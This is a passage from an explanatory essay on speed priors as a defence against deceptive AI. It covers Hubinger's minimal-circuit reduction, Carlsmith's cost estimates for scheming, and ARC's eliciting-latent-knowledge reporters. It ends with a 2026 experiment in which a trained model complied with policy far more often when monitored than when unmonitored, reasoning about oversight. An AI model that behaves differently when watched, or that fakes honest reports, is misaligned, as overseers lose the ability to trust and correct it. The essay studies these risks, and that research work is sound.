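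A commenter gave systems of linear equations as a counterexample. With 100 unknowns that are each 0 or 1, trying every combination takes about $2^{100}$ steps, so a blind search adds about 100 bits, the same as storing the answer. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes about a million steps. That adds about 20 bits, plus the length of the program, which doesn't grow with the number of unknowns. For large systems, elimination therefore gets far more prior weight than a stored answer. Demski had already called his own argument "very fake", and he thought some complex tasks might require a general reasoner.

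### When the cheapest program is a search

Hubinger's answer to Christiano starts from a set of tasks like the image-classification tasks described earlier. Suppose the smallest circuit that does well on average over the set first searches for a policy and then runs it. Suppose also that the search finds a deceptive policy on one of the tasks.

We can now combine all the tasks into one, which starts in a randomly chosen task from the set and stays there. A circuit does well on average in the combined task exactly when it does well on average over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. That circuit runs a deceptive policy on the bad task, so the smallest circuit for a single task can be deceptive.

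The argument works because the fastest search need not find the fastest policy. Suppose a search can find a policy that runs in 100 steps if it looks for 1,000 steps, or one that runs in 50 if it looks for 10,000. If the policy runs once, the totals are 1,100 and 10,050 steps, so a penalty on total time favours the slower policy. It favours the faster one only if the policy will run more than 180 times. Hubinger adds that the policies a search finds quickly are likely to be simple. The inner search could then favour simplicity even if we penalise only running time, which would bring back the original danger.

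The premise that searching takes the least computation is doubtful, since Shah expected the fastest program to already contain good policies. A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof doesn't use this premise. The proof doesn't use the meaning of "deceptive" either, so it holds for any property a policy might have. It shows that if some set of tasks has a smallest circuit that is deceptive on at least one of them, then some single task has a deceptive smallest circuit. The converse is trivial because a set can contain just one task, so the two statements are equivalent.

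Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than he had presented it, and said he included the account of search to make the assumptions plausible. The reduction therefore can't settle Christiano's question by itself. We would still need an example of a set of tasks for which searching takes the fewest gates and sometimes finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger also noted that the circuit in a sense solves every task as well as it can, and that the result doesn't rule out a speed penalty as part of a solution.

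### Attempts to pass the guarantee on

To get around the reduction, we would need a penalty that leads any inner search to apply the same penalty to the policies it considers. Hubinger calls this forwarding the guarantee and left it as an open problem. Researchers have since tried several approaches.

One approach is to require the circuit to be a tree, in which the output of each gate goes to only one place. Parts that solve different tasks then can't share gates, so if the whole circuit is as small as possible, each part must be too. But a tree has to repeat a calculation each time it needs the result. An ordinary circuit can add two 8-bit numbers with 37 gates, while a separate tree for each output bit, using the standard formula for carries, takes 135 in total. For 64-bit numbers, the totals are 317 and 8,255. Apart from the input bits, which any number of gates may use, a lookup table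 made of selectors is already a tree, so the requirement penalises algorithms much more than tables.

Another approach is to give search steps less weight in the penalty. If we count only a thousandth of the search steps in the example above, the totals become 101 steps for the slower policy and 60 for the faster one, so the penalty favours the faster policy. To do this, we have to know which steps belong to the search. We could provide a tool for testing policies that adds little to the penalty, but a model could also use it for other calculations.

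A third approach has the model write its chosen policy as a separate program, and penalises only that program. If the model has seen the input, it can calculate the answer without penalty and write a program that returns it, which is a lookup table with one entry. Without seeing the input, though, it can't fit the policy to the task.

Some mixture of speed and simplicity might also reproduce itself. A simple way to search is to run many programs in parallel, as FAST does, and this favours fast programs as well as short ones. A fast search tends to find short programs. However, the standard theorems for proving that a self-reproducing prior exists require the inner prior to vary continuously with the outer penalty. A small change in the outer penalty can switch which search it favours, which makes the inner prior jump.

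### Misbehaviour on easy inputs

The penalty has to apply to the unwanted computation even when there is no inner search. In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, Colognese defines misbehaviour broadly, as any use of computation that doesn't help performance, from deceptive planning to idling. For every program that misbehaves, we can imagine a version that does no computation at those moments. This version performs equally well with less computation on average, so an average-case penalty favours it, provided training can find it.

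A worst-case penalty can't distinguish the program from its twin if one of them misbehaves only on easy inputs. A penalty on circuit depth has the same weakness, because it penalises extra gates only if they lengthen the longest path.

An average-case penalty still does little about misbehaviour on rare inputs, and nothing about inputs that never occur in training.

Memory is a more serious problem. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, and a deceptive program spends 50 extra steps on each of them working out that it should perform well. This raises the mean by 45 steps. If the program instead stores that conclusion and reads it in one step, the mean rises by only 0.9 steps. A penalty on time favours this change, as it favours a lookup table, because reading a stored result takes fewer steps than computing it. The deceptive program then has almost no disadvantage, since a program with the intended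 goal also has to read its goal. Colognese recognises that memory weakens the argument, especially if the program can carry information from one task to the next. He also notes that a deceptive program may need extra code to decide when to behave differently, and a penalty on length would count against that code.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith suggests that once the conclusion is stored, training might keep it, since it produces good behaviour, and remove the original goal that led to it. A penalty on length or circuit size would encourage this, because the goal takes up space without helping performance. Penalising only running time would not, since the goal adds no steps if its code never runs.

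### Getting a model to report what it knows

A second proposal uses the penalty to obtain truthful answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in 2021, describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. Another part of the system, the reporter, answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in the vault. We train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

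Two different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's own model of the world. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people judge correctly but disagree when the video is misleading.

A penalty on length may not always favour the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, but that model has a fixed size, while the translation could grow without limit as the predictor's concepts move further from ours.

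The same problem arises with time. The simulator has to reason through the whole human model to answer even one question, while the translator may only have to look up a small fraction of the predictor's variables. Suppose the simulator takes a billion steps, and the translator looks up a thousandth of the predictor's variables at one step each. The translator is faster until the predictor has a trillion variables. With ten trillion, the translator takes ten times as long as the simulator.

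The report still presents penalising computation time as more promising than penalising length. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, and the translator can reuse that work. The simulator has to infer this separately from the video, and its answers to hard questions improve with more computation. The translator's time advantage could therefore grow as AI systems become larger, whereas its saving in length can never exceed the length of the human model.

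Whether the penalty favours translation depends on the training questions. If the simulator can answer them all perfectly, its running time is fixed again, and a large enough predictor makes translation slower. Other questions are too hard to help, such as those that require reading an encrypted message, which neither reporter could do. The training data would need questions of intermediate difficulty. Translation would also have to save more time relative to its added length than any other change to the simulator. ARC left open whether such a dataset exists.

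One way to strengthen the penalty is to count the predictor's computation up to the last variable that the reporter uses. The translator can often stop early, while the simulator needs the finished video. However, sometimes it is clear what a person will believe before it is clear what will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either one can then be faster than an honest reporter.

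We could also penalise answers that are inconsistent across inputs. A simulator might then have to consider a huge number of other inputs before answering, so that honest translation takes the least computation. ARC suspects that a way to appear consistent always exists, and that finding it need not take longer as the predictor grows, but it describes this argument as far from watertight.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, several of the counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. One group of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because a translator can distinguish two situations that look identical on camera. A simulator can also vary its answers by using that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations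 that fit the video. If simulation is simple and fast enough, this method is still simpler and faster than translation. These counterexamples would be much weaker under different assumptions about simplicity and speed.

### Why the length penalty has to stay

Hubinger replies in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a strong enough penalty on time favours a table of the training answers over either reporter. We therefore have to keep a substantial penalty on length, and the translator can then lose again because it is too long.

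We can check this with $|p| + \beta \log t$ from the section on rates. Suppose the simulator is 10,000 bits long and takes a billion steps, while the translator is 11,000 bits long and takes a million. A table of 1,000 training questions, at 21 bits each, is 21,000 bits long and takes ten steps.

| Weight on time ($\beta$) | Favoured program |
|---|---|
| Below 100 | Human simulator |
| 100 to about 600 | Direct translator |
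| Above about 600 | Table |

A suitable rate $\beta$ exists here, but none does if the translator has 20,000 bits instead of 11,000. The prior then favours the simulator when $\beta$ is below about 410 and the table when it is above that. Doubling the number of training questions makes the table longer, so the prior favours the translator when $\beta$ is between about 1,000 and 1,300. The amount of data therefore has to grow with the length of the translation.

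Hubinger's objection is decisive in the worst case that ARC wanted to solve, where the translation can be arbitrarily long for a given amount of data. In a more favourable case, some range of rates may work, but we wouldn't know where it is. Programs between the three, such as a simulator that stores some intermediate results, could also score best at those rates instead. Hubinger similarly says that translation has to be the most efficient improvement available.

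He thinks the same difficulty affects the argument about deception, because the intended model may save too little time to make up for its extra length. Circuit size sets a fixed balance between length and time, but he knows of no particular reason why that balance should be right or wrong. He concludes that giving more weight to speed would probably make AI systems safer but might make them less capable, and he doubts that a speed prior could solve the problem alone.

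### How large the extra cost is

Carlsmith asks whether the extra reasoning takes enough computation to matter. He thinks a capable model can probably conclude fairly easily that performing well in training serves its goal. Checking whether circumstances have changed could take much more computation, especially under close oversight, and the model may have to repeat the check. Acting covertly during training would add further computation, but a deceptive model doesn't have to do so.

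He gives a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If deciding to perform well takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the weights in a model with a trillion weights, so a simpler goal would save at most that share. He would be surprised if that saving outweighed the computation used to decide to perform well.

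Comparing percentages assumes an exchange rate between steps and weights. In absolute terms, the deceptive model uses ten more steps and saves up to a million weights, so the break-even rate is 100,000 weights per step. Treating 1% of the steps as equal to 1% of the weights values each step at 100 million weights, which favours the intended model by a factor of 1,000. Under Kt, however, an extra 0.1% of running time adds only about 0.0014 bits, so saving a single bit would be enough to favour the deceptive model.

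Training doesn't directly apply either rate. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation whatever it is used for, so the ten steps matter only if they displace work that would have improved its score. Carlsmith points out that a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or store the conclusion. Other influences, such as how long training lasts or how much space the model has for written reasoning, could also outweigh differences this small.

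His best guess is that the penalty for the extra reasoning is larger than the benefit of the simpler goal, but he gives neither much weight. Developers could make speed matter more by putting models under time pressure or limiting their computation. He notes that taking this too far amounts to using less capable models.

### An experiment from 2026

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested which policy training selects when two earn the same reward. They first trained the language model Kimi K2.6 to maximise its help to all users over time and to treat rules as means to an end, and taught it how oversight works. They then used reinforcement learning in three simulated workplaces, where company policy limited how much the model could help. In one, it had to recommend a more expensive plan than the user needed.

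Every training episode was monitored, so a model that always complied would earn the same reward as one that complied only when monitored. The researchers measured how much more often the model complied when monitored than when unmonitored. Across the three workplaces, this gap was 1 to 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 43 to 95 afterwards.

A control model without the implanted aims received the same reinforcement learning. It showed no such gap in two of the workplaces and a limited one in the third, where its written reasoning was mostly about following the policy. Because both policies earned the same reward, the model's earlier training largely determined which one it learned.

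The extra computation was visible in the model's written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about oversight in 92% to 100% of the cases where it complied under monitoring, compared with 2% to 26% before. The reward depended only on the quality of the work and compliance with the policy, so the model wasn't penalised for this reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't test a speed prior, but it does show that training can strengthen a conditional policy despite its extra computation.

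Repeating the experiment with a penalty on reasoning tokens would be a more direct test. Researchers would have to measure the gap in compliance as well as the length of the reasoning, because a model that had stored the conclusion could write much less about oversight and still behave the same way.
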